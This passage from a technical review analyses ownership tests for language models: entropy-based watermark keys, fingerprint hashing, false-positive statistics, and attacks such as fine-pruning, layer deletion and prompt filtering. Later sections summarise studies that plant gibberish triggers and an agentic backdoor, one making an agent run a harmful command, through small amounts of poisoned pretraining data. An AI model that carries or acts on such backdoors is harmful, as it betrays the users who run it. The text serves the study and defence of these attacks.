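The fit assumes that the normal shape continues beyond the data. At 11.8, about three standard deviations out, the curve gives a rate of 0.94 in 1,000, close to the counted rate. The other two thresholds lie nearly five and six standard deviations out. A sum of 16 independent scores tends towards a normal distribution, but the approximation is worst in the far tail. Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which has somewhat heavier tails, could give the same 1-in-1,000 threshold of 11.8 and still exceed 18.3 about 38 times in a million. Liu and colleagues therefore call the two rarer rates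 model-based. By the 3/n rule, confirming a rate of 1 in a million directly would take about three million independent trials without an error.

For the entropy test, a false positive rate estimated from a fitted tail could be badly wrong. Masrani and colleagues train the model to behave like a switch, so a wrong key may do almost nothing or may set off the full response. If most wrong keys changed the entropy by about 0.2 nats in either direction and the threshold γ were 5 nats, a normal curve fitted to those small changes would put the threshold 25 standard deviations from the mean and give a false positive rate below 10⁻¹³⁰. The measured rate for Llama 2 with one added layer was 1.5 percent.

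Liu and colleagues also checked whether a threshold based on decoys, which are wrong keys tested on a marked model, works for unmarked models. They set it for a false positive rate of 1 percent and applied it to runs without the mark. The rate was 1 percent or less in three of the four combinations of model and robot. In the fourth, it was 2.0 percent for single runs and 2.4 percent for groups of 16. They attribute this to regularities in the unmarked robot's movements that happen to line up weakly with the key's numbers.

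### Several prompts with one key

An owner can make the entropy test stricter by using ten prompts and requiring at least nine detections. If a wrong key passed each prompt independently with a probability of 1.5 percent, the chance of nine or more passes would be

10 × 0.015⁹ × 0.985 + 0.015¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁶

But the ten prompts share one key and, as with the PAWS results, a few keys may work on nearly every prompt without this being visible in the average. The next table shows three invented patterns that all match the measured average of 1.5 percent.

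| Behaviour of wrong keys | Chance of passing at least 9 of 10 prompts |
|---|---|
| Every key passes each prompt independently, 1.5 percent of the time | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1 percent of keys pass 90 percent of prompts, and the rest pass 0.6 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 1.5 percent of keys pass every prompt, and the rest pass none | 1.5 percent |

A wrong key passes an average of 0.15 prompts out of ten. That average alone guarantees that at most 0.15/9, or 1.7 percent, of wrong keys pass nine or more. The published data don't show where the true share falls between 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 1.7 percent.

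*AutoMark* (2026), which deals with watermarks in text, has a formula for this situation. It gives each key its own false positive rate and calls a key "bad" if that rate is higher than intended. If at most a share β of keys are bad, and a good key passes the combined test with a probability of at most r, then a random key passes with a probability of at most

β + (1 − β) r

Adding prompts shrinks r but does not change β. With r at 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, only β matters, and measuring it requires trying more keys. The owner should run the full ten-prompt test with each of n wrong keys and count the keys that pass, as Riaño and colleagues do. If 300 keys all fail, the upper limit on β is 1 percent. This takes 3,000 keyed completions but only ten plain ones, because every key can share the same plain prompts.

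The robot watermark largely avoids bad keys because its generator also takes in a number that changes with every run, so a key that matches one run by luck has no advantage in the next. Liu and colleagues searched for a key that scored high on a single run, and the one they found scored −1.3 over a group of runs, compared with 39.0 for the private key. In the entropy test, the key is the same string every time.

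The false positive rate on unmarked models is harder to limit this way, because n is then the number of models. Even if the private key fails on all 50 unrelated models tested, the rate could still be almost 6 percent. Many public models also share training data or a common ancestor, so 50 of them provide less evidence than 50 independent models would.

### Many keys and many suspects

Suppose an owner has 50 clients and tries all 50 keys on a suspect model that carries none of them. If each key has a 1 percent chance of passing, and the keys are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the acceptable overall false-positive rate by the number of tests and hold each test to the result. It works even if the tests are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events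 happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances.

The examples below allow a 1 percent chance of any false accusation in the whole search. The last column applies the 3/n rule.

| Search | Tests | Allowed error per test | Error-free trials needed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 key, 1 suspect | 1 | 1 percent | 300 |
| 50 keys, 1 suspect | 50 | 0.02 percent | 15,000 |
| 1 key, 1,000 suspects | 1,000 | 0.001 percent | 300,000 |
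| 50 keys, 1,000 suspects | 50,000 | 0.00002 percent | 15 million |

Each threshold or set of prompts an owner tries also counts as a test. An owner who tries five values of γ and reports the one that worked has run five tests. *AutoMark* divides its error allowance among all the combinations of settings it considers.

Few owners could run 15 million trials, but a two-stage search needs far fewer. Suppose an owner puts two unrelated private keys into each copy and screens 1,000 unmarked services with the first key, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. About ten services will pass by mistake. The owner then compares the second key with 999 random decoys on each of those ten, and accuses a service only if the second key causes the largest entropy change. An unmarked model has a 0.1 percent chance of failing this test, so the chance of any false accusation across the ten services is about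 1 percent. Testing the first key again on new prompts would not work as well, because a string that disturbs a particular model once will probably do so again. Masrani and colleagues put only one key in each copy, so it is unknown whether two keys would interfere with each other.

### Keys chosen after the fact

All these calculations assume that the key was fixed before anyone examined the suspect model. A dishonest claimant can examine the model first and then choose a key that fits it. Riaño and colleagues tested this on a small unmarked network with 32-bit keys. A random key matched 13 bits, while a key made by choosing places and bits that already agreed with the network matched all 32.

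Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, prevent the claimant from choosing which response goes with which question. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short responses, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt", and the cryptographic hash function SHA-256 sets the pairing. SHA-256 turns any text into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation or force to a chosen value. The owner hashes each question together with all ten questions and the full list of responses. The last byte of the result, a number from 0 to 255, determines the response that the owner trains the model to give to that question.

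Changing a single comma in one question reshuffles all ten responses, so a claimant cannot ask someone else's model ten questions and then present its answers as a secret fingerprint.

A model counts as the owner's if at least two of its ten answers match the target responses. Russinovich and colleagues found that the average probability of the target response was below 1 in 1,000 in four unmarked models. If the rate is 1 in 1,000 and the questions are independent, the chance of two or more matches is 4.48 × 10⁻⁵. Sun and colleagues repeated the method on three other unmarked models and found no matches in 30 questions, which is too few to rule out a rate of nearly 10 percent per question.

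The hash does not stop a claimant from searching through sets of questions. Russinovich and colleagues put the chance of guessing all ten responses at 1 in 256¹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴, but their rule requires only two matches. A claimant could record a model's answers to a large pool of questions, fill the response list with the phrases that open those answers, and test sets of ten questions on their own computer until one passes. Each set would have about a 0.07 percent chance of two matches, so the search would take about 1,500 attempts and a fraction of a second. Requiring eight matches would raise this to about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts, and a marked model that gives each response 90 percent of the time would still pass 93 percent of the time.

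Russinovich and colleagues settle disputes in favour of whoever can show a fingerprint on the earliest public version of the model. This helps against someone who took the model later and added their own fingerprint, but not against someone who searches for a set of questions that fits the model, because those questions could fit the earliest version just as well.

A more general protection is for the owner to commit to the key by publishing a reliably dated hash of it before releasing the model. The hash does not reveal the key, but once the owner discloses the key in a dispute, anyone can check that it produces the same hash. *DAWN* (2019) proposed posting these hashes on a public, time-stamped bulletin board and giving priority to the model whose hash appeared first. Riaño and colleagues hash the key together with the names of the owner and the release and a hash of the marked model itself.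 *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants*, a 2025 paper on marks for networks that process graphs, adds a long random number to the hashed data so that an outsider cannot find a short key by checking guesses against the published hash. It also requires the owner to fix the detector and any correction for multiple tests before seeing a suspect model.

Masrani and colleagues list protection against fraudulent claims among the requirements for a good watermark, but their procedure includes no commitment. An owner could add one by hashing the private key, the prompts, γ and the required number of detections together with a random number. Each client's key would need its own entry, and every entry counts as a test in the Bonferroni correction. Riaño and colleagues warn that registering a great many keys raises the chance that one will later match another person's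 model.

Registering evidence by a certain date does not prevent every false claim. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, a 2023 paper, considers an accuser who prepares evidence that works on any model trained on similar data, and who can therefore register it before the victim's model exists. The equivalent for the entropy test would be a string designed to confuse most language models. Random decoys would not expose it, because the string is designed rather than drawn at random and could beat them on many unmarked models.

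The claimant should therefore have no control over the key. In *iSeal* (2025), an outside authority draws the key and gives the owner what they need to train it into the model. The private key for an entropy test could also be a hash of the owner's name, the release and a random number from such an authority. Masrani and colleagues' keys already look like hexadecimal strings, the usual way of writing a SHA-256 hash, so their training method would need no change.

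## Fine-tuning, pruning and filtering as threats to the test

Someone who holds the weights of a marked model can alter them, and someone who runs the model as a service also controls its prompts and replies. Masrani and colleagues tested three alterations to the weights, assuming that the attacker can spot the added layers. They did not test filtering of prompts or replies by the host, which is probably the bigger threat to a mark that appears as gibberish.

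### Ten epochs of fine-tuning

In the first test, Masrani and colleagues fine-tuned a marked BERT on five classification tasks for ten epochs, instead of the three used in their main experiments. The mark outlasted the rare-word trigger of Gu and colleagues, which stopped working after one epoch on most tasks. That trigger survived on SST-2 and IMDB, the two film-review datasets, because Masrani and colleagues had implanted it using the same kind of task.

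Detection with the private key was low in the first epochs and rose with more training, whereas one would expect it to fall if training were erasing the mark. Early in training, a classifier's output has high entropy even without the key, so the key can raise it very little. This doesn't help a host evade detection, because a classifier at that stage is useless. Accuracy levelled off after about three epochs in nearly all the runs.

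Masrani and colleagues define the fine-tuning attack as training either for far too long or with a large learning rate, but they describe only the longer training. They also ran it only on BERT, so it is unknown how well the mark in GPT-2 or Llama 2 would survive if a client trained the model to follow instructions. Their list of settings gives a keyed share of 50 percent for both the marking and the client's fine-tuning. The second figure is probably a mistake, since a client would not have the key. If it is accurate, the fine-tuning reinforced the mark, and the test provides very little evidence that the mark would survive a real attack.

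### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning removes the neurons that respond least to ordinary input, because the reaction to a secret trigger may depend on them, and then trains the model briefly to repair the damage. Masrani and colleagues pruned half of each passthrough layer in BERT, using about 1,000 samples from the client's task. They then trained the rest of those layers for one epoch and left all other weights unchanged.

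| Dataset and version | Detection rate, before → after | Wrong-key false positive rate, before → after | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, PTL-1 | 0.911 → 0.494 | 0.015 → 0.078 | 0.763 |
| 20 Newsgroups, PTL-135 | 0.826 → 0.729 | 0.016 → 0.307 | 0.766 |
| 20 Newsgroups, PTL-358 | 0.991 → 0.864 | 0.000 → 0.013 | 0.935 |
| SST-2, PTL-1 | 0.999 → 0.937 | 0.007 → 0.033 | 0.983 |
| SST-2, PTL-135 | 1.000 → 0.997 | 0.003 → 0.002 | 0.999 |
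| SST-2, PTL-358 | 0.999 → 1.000 | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.999 |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random prompt with the private key shows a larger entropy change than a random prompt with a wrong key. An AUC of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance.

The attack had almost no effect on SST-2, but on 20 Newsgroups it badly damaged two of the three versions. The attacker lost little by it, since accuracy stayed within one percentage point of its earlier value in every case. The paper does not explain the gap between the datasets. 20 Newsgroups is by far the smaller one, and full-parameter training also had its worst result there, so perhaps the mark was weaker from the start.

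Masrani and colleagues see a clear trend that more layers make the mark more robust. The 20 Newsgroups figures only partly support this. PTL-135 and PTL-358 both have three added layers, yet PTL-135 has almost the same AUC as PTL-1. The position of the layers may matter more than their number, or the difference may be due to chance, since the paper gives one figure per version and no measure of spread.

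An owner can still use a detection rate of 0.494, but only if wrong keys do much worse. Suppose the owner tries 20 prompts and requires at least six detections. If the prompts are independent, the private key passes about 98 percent of the time and a wrong key about 0.3 percent. As before, a few wrong keys that work on nearly every prompt would make the test unreliable.

### Deleting the added layers

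That gap disappeared in one case of the third test. Masrani and colleagues marked GPT-2, deleted every passthrough layer, and trained the remaining model on OpenWebText for 100,000 steps, as many as they had used to mark it.

| Version | Detection rate | Wrong-key false positive rate | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTL-1 | 0.994 → 0.876 | 0.002 → 0.863 | 0.233 → 0.222 | 45.6 → 45.9 |
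| PTL-147 | 1.000 → 0.916 | 0.000 → 0.002 | 0.250 → 0.177 | 44.6 → 82.8 |
| PTL-13579 | 1.000 → 0.954 | 0.000 → 0.002 | 0.235 → 0.073 | 51.8 → 67.1 |

With one added layer, the detection rate is 0.876, but wrong keys also reach the threshold on 86 percent of prompts, so the model now breaks down for almost any string of this kind. If an owner with 50 clients tried every key on this copy, about 42 of the 49 wrong keys would produce a detection on a typical prompt. In their discussion of the results, Masrani and colleagues report the drops in detection for three and five layers but not this false positive rate.

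A different threshold might still separate the keys. The usual choice is the point on the ROC curve closest to perfect detection with no false positives. The published pair of rates is 0.87 from that ideal, which is worse than the 0.71 from flagging prompts by coin toss. So either Masrani and colleagues kept the threshold from before the attack, or wrong keys now often raise the entropy more than the private key does. The first seems more likely, and in that case a higher γ could recover some of the difference. An AUC would have shown which explanation is right, but they give none for this experiment.

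If an ordinary GPT-2 rarely breaks down when given a random string, a copy that does so 86 percent of the time probably descends from some marked model, even without a difference between keys. The owner could not say whose model it was, however, and nobody has measured how often unmarked models break down this way, which is the test's false positive rate.

When the attacker removes three or five layers, the private key still works and wrong keys almost never do, but the removal damages the model. With five layers removed, it correctly predicts the last word of a LAMBADA passage only 7 percent of the time. Its perplexity on those words rises from 97 to 1,562, so it gives the right word about one sixteenth of its former probability. On BoolQ, all three versions score 0.002 or less because they hardly ever produce a usable "yes" or "no".

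Masrani and colleagues conclude that adding layers is an effective defence. It may deter thieves, since one who deletes five layers ends up with a model that nobody would pay for. But for the same reason, the detection rate of 0.954 is a poor guide to how well the test works on copies that an owner is likely to meet. A thief who deletes a single layer keeps a model about as good as before on everything except BoolQ, and the published test no longer identifies it.

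### Where the reaction could survive

The reaction to the key survived the deletion of the passthrough layers, so it must be stored at least partly elsewhere. It is most likely in the original weights that were not frozen during the marking, which are the prediction head and, in BERT, the last layer. Unlike the head, which processes one hidden state at a time, the last layer can combine the pieces of a key that are spread over several tokens. Masrani and colleagues do not say whether they also unfroze GPT-2's last layer.

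GPT-2 normally uses the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to score them at the end. If the training software kept this arrangement, training the head also changed how the model reads the key's tokens, so the reaction could also begin at the bottom of the network.

Training on web text for 100,000 steps unsurprisingly did not remove the reaction to the private key, wherever that reaction resides in the model. The key does not occur in that text, so training does not penalize the model for reacting to it. Wrong keys do not occur there either, which may be why training did not correct the one-layer version's reaction to them. This does not explain why the other two versions stayed selective.

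The damage is harder to explain. Deleting a layer that copies its input should have no noticeable effect, and deleting one added layer had little. With five, the rest of the network had evidently come to depend on what the added layers did to ordinary text. Small copying errors in the five layers could add up, and the head could have adapted to them during the marking. Still, 100,000 steps of ordinary training should probably repair most of that, unless the attacker trained only a small part of the network. The paper does not specify which weights changed. Measuring detection and accuracy right after the deletion, before any retraining, would show how much of the result comes from the deletion and how much from the retraining.

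### Filtering strange prompts and broken replies

A host can filter prompts and replies without changing the model's weights, refusing prompts that contain strange strings or withholding replies that make no sense.

To test how easily a host could do this, *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab et al., 2025) used GPT-5 mini to judge whether a prompt or a reply looked like part of an ownership test. GPT-5 mini caught the prompts and replies of an older method that uses random strings, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 3 percent of 1,000 ordinary ones. It caught none of the prompts from two methods that use natural questions, and relatively few of their replies.

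The older method was easy to detect, though. The sample prompt that Gloaguen and colleagues print is a jumble of Chinese, Japanese and Cyrillic characters, followed by the words "A hint: this is a FINGERPRINT message." A short hexadecimal string is less conspicuous, since programmers often paste such strings into prompts, but the reply could still give it away. No one has run this judge on near-uniform output, but it would very likely flag a page of "with", "of" and "and". A host who can see the model's probabilities could detect such output without a judge.

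On a service with a million requests a day, a filter with a 3 percent false alarm rate would wrongly refuse 30,000 requests a day from paying customers. Filtering replies can also expose the host. If the service refuses prompts with the private key but answers the same prompts with 99 wrong keys, the refusals are a sign of the mark. But if the host returns an ordinary answer from another model instead of refusing, the owner has nothing to measure.

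A strange key is useful to an owner because it can survive fine-tuning. Nasery and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give set responses to random strings of words, and the model kept those responses well through later fine-tuning. They guess that ordinary training data looks nothing like the strings, so training on it barely changes how the model responds to them. When they instead paired 1,024 natural English prompts with random responses, with their usual safeguards for the model's quality, only 9 percent of the pairs survived. The strangeness that makes a key durable also makes it easy to spot, and the private key of the entropy test has the same problem.

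Nasery and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing less outlandish responses. For a natural prompt, they exclude the most likely next tokens that together make up 80 percent of the probability, then pick at random from the next three, which gives a sensible but uncommon response. Under the same conditions, 77 percent of these prompt-response pairs survived, and the model could hold 24,576 of them without a significant loss of quality. The entropy test cannot use this solution for its output, because a near-uniform distribution is never a sensible reply. It could perhaps use a natural phrase as its key, but this would cause more accidental breakdowns.

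Even a host with no interest in ownership tests can interfere with them. When Nasery and colleagues wrapped each prompt in extra instructions, as many services do, detection fell from 99 to 55 percent. It recovered to 98 or 99 percent once they included such instructions in training. Masrani and colleagues insert the key at random positions, which should help with wrappers, but they did not test any. In the literature on erasing and suppressing fingerprints, memorised prompts and responses often fail, even after changes hosts make for ordinary reasons.

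### A signal spread through ordinary answers

Gloaguen and colleagues trained a text watermark into the weights instead of using secret prompts and strange replies. The watermark covers only one subject or language, which was French in their main experiments. A secret rule picks a new quarter of the vocabulary to favour at each step. The training target for French text is the original model's distribution with the logits of the favoured tokens raised by 4, which multiplies their odds against the others by about 55. For all other text, the target is the original distribution.

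To test a suspect, the owner asks 1,000 everyday questions in French, joins the answers together and counts the favoured tokens. In text from an unmarked model, about 25 percent of tokens should be favoured. The test statistic is

Z = (g − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

where g is the observed share and n the number of tokens, leaving out a small correction for repeated contexts. For a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, Z has to exceed 3.09. In a single answer of 200 tokens, that takes a share of 34.5 percent. In 100,000 tokens, 25.4 percent is enough, so the owner can make up for a weakened signal by asking more questions.

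This approach also addresses false positives on unmarked models, which Masrani and colleagues did not measure. The owner draws the secret rule at random, and an unrelated model's text cannot depend on it, so the calculation gives the error rate. As with the decoy keys, this rate is an average over possible rules.

Gloaguen and colleagues marked three models with between one and eight billion parameters. They detected the mark in all five repetitions of every test, across 25 ordinary changes in deployment and five attacks designed against this method. They never detected it in the unmarked originals. The attacks included further training on French conversations. Even an instruction to answer only in English did not remove the signal, because the questions were still in French. Two older methods, including that of Nasery and colleagues, failed on all three models after pruning to 50 percent.

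Marking a model makes its French answers worse. On a scale from 0 to 10, GPT-5 mini rated the largest model's French answers at 6.9 before marking and 4.8 after, and the smallest model's at 5.1 before and 3.2 after. Scores on a French benchmark fell by only one to three percentage points, so marking seems to have hurt the writing more than the accuracy. A boost below 4 does less damage but requires more questions.

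Like any text watermark, this one needs a subject that leaves the model some freedom in choosing words, so mathematics is a poor choice. Sun and colleagues used mathematics when they retested the method against their own, which may have hurt detection. They also trained only a small set of additional weights. Detection worked in both Qwen models they tried, but in Llama 3.2 3B it failed in seven of 19 altered conditions, including a lower temperature and greedy decoding. After further training, it survived on only one of four datasets. The perfect record of Gloaguen and colleagues therefore seems to depend on a good choice of subject and perhaps on thorough training.

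Sun and colleagues' own mark shapes how a model phrases its conclusions. It was detected in all 57 combinations of model and condition and after all four rounds of further training, with no false positives on three unmarked models. It also spread to a new model trained on 1,000 of the marked model's answers, even when only 50 of the questions were mathematical. A near-uniform mark could hardly spread this way, because the answers would show no trace of it unless the questions contained the key.

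### What a disclosed key gives away

A host can log every prompt it receives, so an owner who tests a service also reveals the secret prompt. Nasery and colleagues advise owners to assume the worst case, in which a secret prompt becomes public, and therefore useless, after one test. *iSeal* points out that in a lawsuit the owner or a neutral examiner has to present at least one prompt and its response, and the accused will see both.

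The entropy test relies on a single secret string, the key. A host who knows the key can block it without refusing ordinary customers, share it with others who run the same copy, or train the model to ignore it. Publishing a hash of the key in advance lets the owner prove they had it first, but doesn't make an exposed key reusable. Other clients' copies are still protected because each has its own key. An owner could also train several keys into each copy and use a different one for each test, provided that the keys don't interfere with each other.

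If each client's copy has its own secret prompts, clients can evade the test by working together. A prompt that makes one copy produce gibberish leaves the others fluent, so three clients who run their copies side by side and return the majority answer would never return the gibberish. Nasery and colleagues counter this by giving each secret prompt to a random selection of copies, so that any small group of clients has some prompts in common. In their simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluding clients, the owner could almost always identify one of the three, but each copy needed about 500 secret prompts.

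Disclosure harms the owner less when the watermark is on French text. A host that knows the subject can evade the test by refusing all questions in French, but then it loses its French-speaking customers.

*iSeal* keeps part of the secret outside the model. A key of 32 hexadecimal characters determines the weights of a small separate network, the encoder, which turns a sentence into a coded string. The owner trains the language model to turn such strings back into the original sentences, with extra symbols for correcting errors. To test a suspect model, a judge encodes a sentence, sends the string to the service and checks whether the reply resembles the sentence closely enough, so a host cannot escape detection by changing a few words. Because the judge picks a new sentence for each dispute, old pairs are of little use for blocking or erasing the mark.

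In the published experiments, the method identified all 12 marked models, and it kept working after an attacker trained a model to forget a disclosed pair. Strings made with guessed keys never worked, even when the guess differed from the real key in only one place. But the security argument covers only a limited number of disclosed pairs, and the encoder in most of the experiments is linear. Enough independent pairs determine a linear function, so an owner who discloses pairs in many court cases might eventually reveal the encoder.

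The coded strings are also at least as conspicuous as the entropy test's private key, because the entire prompt is hexadecimal. *iSeal* protects an owner whose opponent has seen earlier tests, but a host who refuses to answer meaningless prompts would block the test from the first prompt.

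## Gibberish triggers planted in pretraining data

Masrani and colleagues started from finished models and built the near-uniform target into the training loss. A model can also learn to produce gibberish after a trigger from its training text alone, without added layers or a special loss. Security researchers study this as an attack on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Much of that corpus comes from the public web, so outsiders can try to poison it by adding harmful documents. The poisoned models in these experiments have up to 13 billion weights, about a hundred times as many as the smallest GPT-2.

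### From poisoned text to a chatbot

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. A small share of those tokens came from documents in which gibberish follows a trigger string. They then turned the models into chatbots in two common steps, training them on clean example answers and then on clean pairs of better and worse answers.

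Poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens made the finished chatbots reply with gibberish to as many as 100 percent of the prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, they wrote gibberish no more often than unpoisoned models did.

Zhang and colleagues count a reply as gibberish if its perplexity under a second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is above 100. This means that the second model assigns the reply's tokens a geometric mean probability below 1 percent.

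They also put the trigger into prompts for unpoisoned models as a baseline, a control that Masrani and colleagues left out for GPT-2 and Llama 2. The control is small, though. Even if the trigger had no effect on five unpoisoned models, one of each size, it could still affect as many as 45 percent of unrelated models, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. The five models would also share a design and a training corpus.

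Further runs cut the poisoned share of the pretraining data by a factor of ten each time. A share of 0.01 percent worked about as well as 0.1 percent. At 0.001 percent the reaction was still clear after chatbot training, but at 0.0001 percent it was not.

### A fixed number of documents

All of these models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the share of poisoned text from the effect of its quantity. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues varied the two independently. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text, as developers usually do. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

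At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the trigger, and 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

The two studies agree quite well if one converts their figures to tokens, using the average document length that Souly and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Poisoned tokens | Clear reaction to the trigger |
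|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.0001 percent | 100,000 | No |
| Souly and colleagues, 100 documents | 168,000 | No |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | 420,000 | Yes |
| Souly and colleagues, 500 documents | 840,000 | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.001 percent | 1,000,000 | Yes |

The comparison is rough, because the documents differ in length and only Zhang and colleagues measured the reaction after chatbot training.

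This suggests that an owner does not necessarily need more keyed examples to mark a very large model than to mark a small one. Masrani and colleagues used about 400,000 keyed samples for GPT-2. That may be far more than a model needs to learn to break down in some way, although their target was stricter than gibberish.

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, then measured how much the trigger increased the average perplexity of the continuations. They consider the damage noticeable once the increase reaches 50. With 250 or more poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size.

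This measure uses the same paired design as the entropy change, but a difference in perplexity is harder to interpret. Perplexity is an exponential, so a difference in nats corresponds to a ratio of perplexities. A rise from 10 to 60 is 1.8 nats and a rise from 100 to 150 is only 0.4, though both are increases of 50. A weak model therefore reaches a fixed threshold of 50 more easily, because its ordinary text already has a high perplexity.

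Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, published more detailed charts. With 250 documents, the increase was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest. So the reaction varied in strength, even though every model size needed the same number of documents. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between 355 and 460.

The charts also include a rough control, the 24 models whose training data included only 100 poisoned documents. These models had barely learned the trigger, and none wrote gibberish when it appeared, so an odd string in the prompt is evidently not enough to make a trained model do so. It can still raise a small model's perplexity. In the model with 600 million parameters, perplexity was roughly 50 to 100 after a trigger it had not yet learned, compared with 25 to 50 for the control text.

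### An unpoisoned twin

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the gibberish experiment with OLMo 2, a model family whose training data and code are public. To save money, they ran ten unrelated experiments in one training run of a model with 1.5 billion weights. The gibberish documents made up 0.01 percent of its 210 billion training tokens.

Their unpoisoned model had the same design and starting weights as the poisoned one and was trained on the same text in the same order, except for the 1.8 percent that the ten experiments replaced. The trigger produced gibberish only in the poisoned model, according to the perplexity test that Zhang and colleagues used. Without the trigger, the two models behaved alike.

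A twin is an excellent control for showing that the poisoned text caused the reaction, but it is less useful for estimating the false positive rate, because most models an owner suspects will be unrelated models. The experiment also does not test the lower limit of 250 documents, because 0.01 percent of this corpus is 21 million tokens, about 50 times as many as 250 documents contain. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested the trigger before any chatbot training.

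The same model has a second trigger, which makes it repeat its prompt. In the printed examples, the first trigger produces gibberish and the second produces a faithful copy of the question. Two triggers with different effects can evidently coexist, which partly answers a question Masrani and colleagues left open, whether a model can hold more than one key. But two keys for the entropy test would have the same effect, so the model might learn a looser rule about which strings set it off.

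### Which reactions last

Gibberish seems to survive later training better than more elaborate responses to a trigger do. Zhang and colleagues also planted a trigger meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests. After chatbot training, the trigger had no measurable effect on compliance, but it still changed the replies, which often became incoherent. A model that has partly lost the intended response to a trigger may produce incoherent text instead.

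Souly and colleagues saw something similar with their English-to-German trigger. Further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the reaction. Training on 2,000 German questions with English answers brought it almost to zero, though none of the questions contained the trigger. They did not put their gibberish models through chatbot training, so the evidence that the gibberish reaction survives it comes from Zhang and colleagues and covers models only up to 7 billion weights.

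Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger that makes an AI agent run a harmful command on the user's computer, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The reaction survived both steps of chatbot training and a third stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. But when the trigger was a rare string, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5 percent of prompts. The gibberish reaction was much stronger, even though Zhang and colleagues counted single replies rather than any success in 32 attempts.

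This is probably because a command has to be exactly right, whereas gibberish can be written in countless ways. If so, the entropy test checks for about the easiest behavior a model could remember.

### Perplexity and entropy

None of the gibberish experiments reports the entropy of the tested model's distribution. Perplexity depends instead on a finished text and a scoring model:

ln PPL = −(1/T) Σₜ ln q(xₜ)

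where T is the number of tokens and q(xₜ) the scoring model's probability for token xₜ. Entropy depends only on p, the tested model's own distribution, and covers every token that the model could have written.

The two are related. If the tested model samples from its full distribution and both models use the same tokens, then on average

ln PPL = H(p) + D(p‖q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), averaged over the positions in the text. It measures how badly the scoring model's predictions fit the tested model's, and it is never negative. A text can therefore have high perplexity because the tested model picked its words at random, or because it gave high probability to words that the scoring model rated as unlikely.

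High entropy therefore guarantees high perplexity, at least on average, but the reverse does not hold. A model whose output has more than 4.6 nats of entropy will typically exceed the perplexity limit of 100, since ln 100 is about 4.6.

The formula also gives an upper limit on entropy, which holds for any scoring model, including the one Souly and colleagues used but do not name. Most of the triggered texts in Anthropic's charts have an average perplexity of at most about 600, so the entropy of the output was at most about ln 600, or 6.4 nats. Uniform output would reach 10.8 nats even with GPT-2's vocabulary. Unless the sampling program cut off unlikely tokens, these models learned to write disjointed text without coming close to a uniform distribution.

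An entropy test would probably still have detected the trigger. The control texts of the larger models have a perplexity below about 30, or an entropy below about 3.4 nats. The gibberish differed between poisoned documents, so the models had no single string to reproduce, and much of the 6.4 nats is presumably real randomness.

### A memorised nonsense string

When a model has memorised a single random string, the entropy of its predictions can be close to zero even though the string is still random. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, trained models up to 100 times on the same string of 1,024 random letters. At first the models learned only which letters occur in the string, and their entropy rose to its maximum, which for 26 letters is 3.26 nats. In Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, this peak came after about eight passes. The model then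 began to memorise the order of the letters, and its entropy fell towards zero.

However, a string of random letters would not count as gibberish under Zhang and colleagues' rule. Once a scoring model infers the alphabet, it has only 26 options at each step, so the perplexity settles near 26. Speicher and colleagues found that Llama 2 models need only about 100 tokens to infer the alphabet.

A clearer example is a GPT-2 that responds to its trigger with one fixed string of tokens, drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Suppose it has memorised the string and gives each correct token a probability of 0.999, with the rest spread evenly over the other tokens. The entropy of its output is then about 0.02 nats per token. A scoring model that was not trained on the string cannot do better on average than a uniform guess, so the string's perplexity under that model will be around 50,257 or higher.

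| Behaviour of the tested model | Entropy (nats) | Perplexity under a scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a predictable answer that the scoring model also expects | 0.15 | About 1.2 |
| Samples from a uniform distribution over GPT-2's vocabulary | 10.82 | 50,257 or higher |
| Recites a memorised string of random tokens | 0.02 | Around 50,257 or higher |
| Has a near-uniform distribution, but greedy decoding repeats one word | About 10.8 | Low after the first few words |

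The entropy test misses the third model's obvious reaction to the key. If the plain prompt gives 0.15 nats, the entropy change is −0.13 nats. A perplexity test would detect the reaction from a single reply. In the fourth case, the entropy test works if the owner can see the probabilities, but a perplexity test may miss the key because the scoring model soon assigns the repeated word a high probability.

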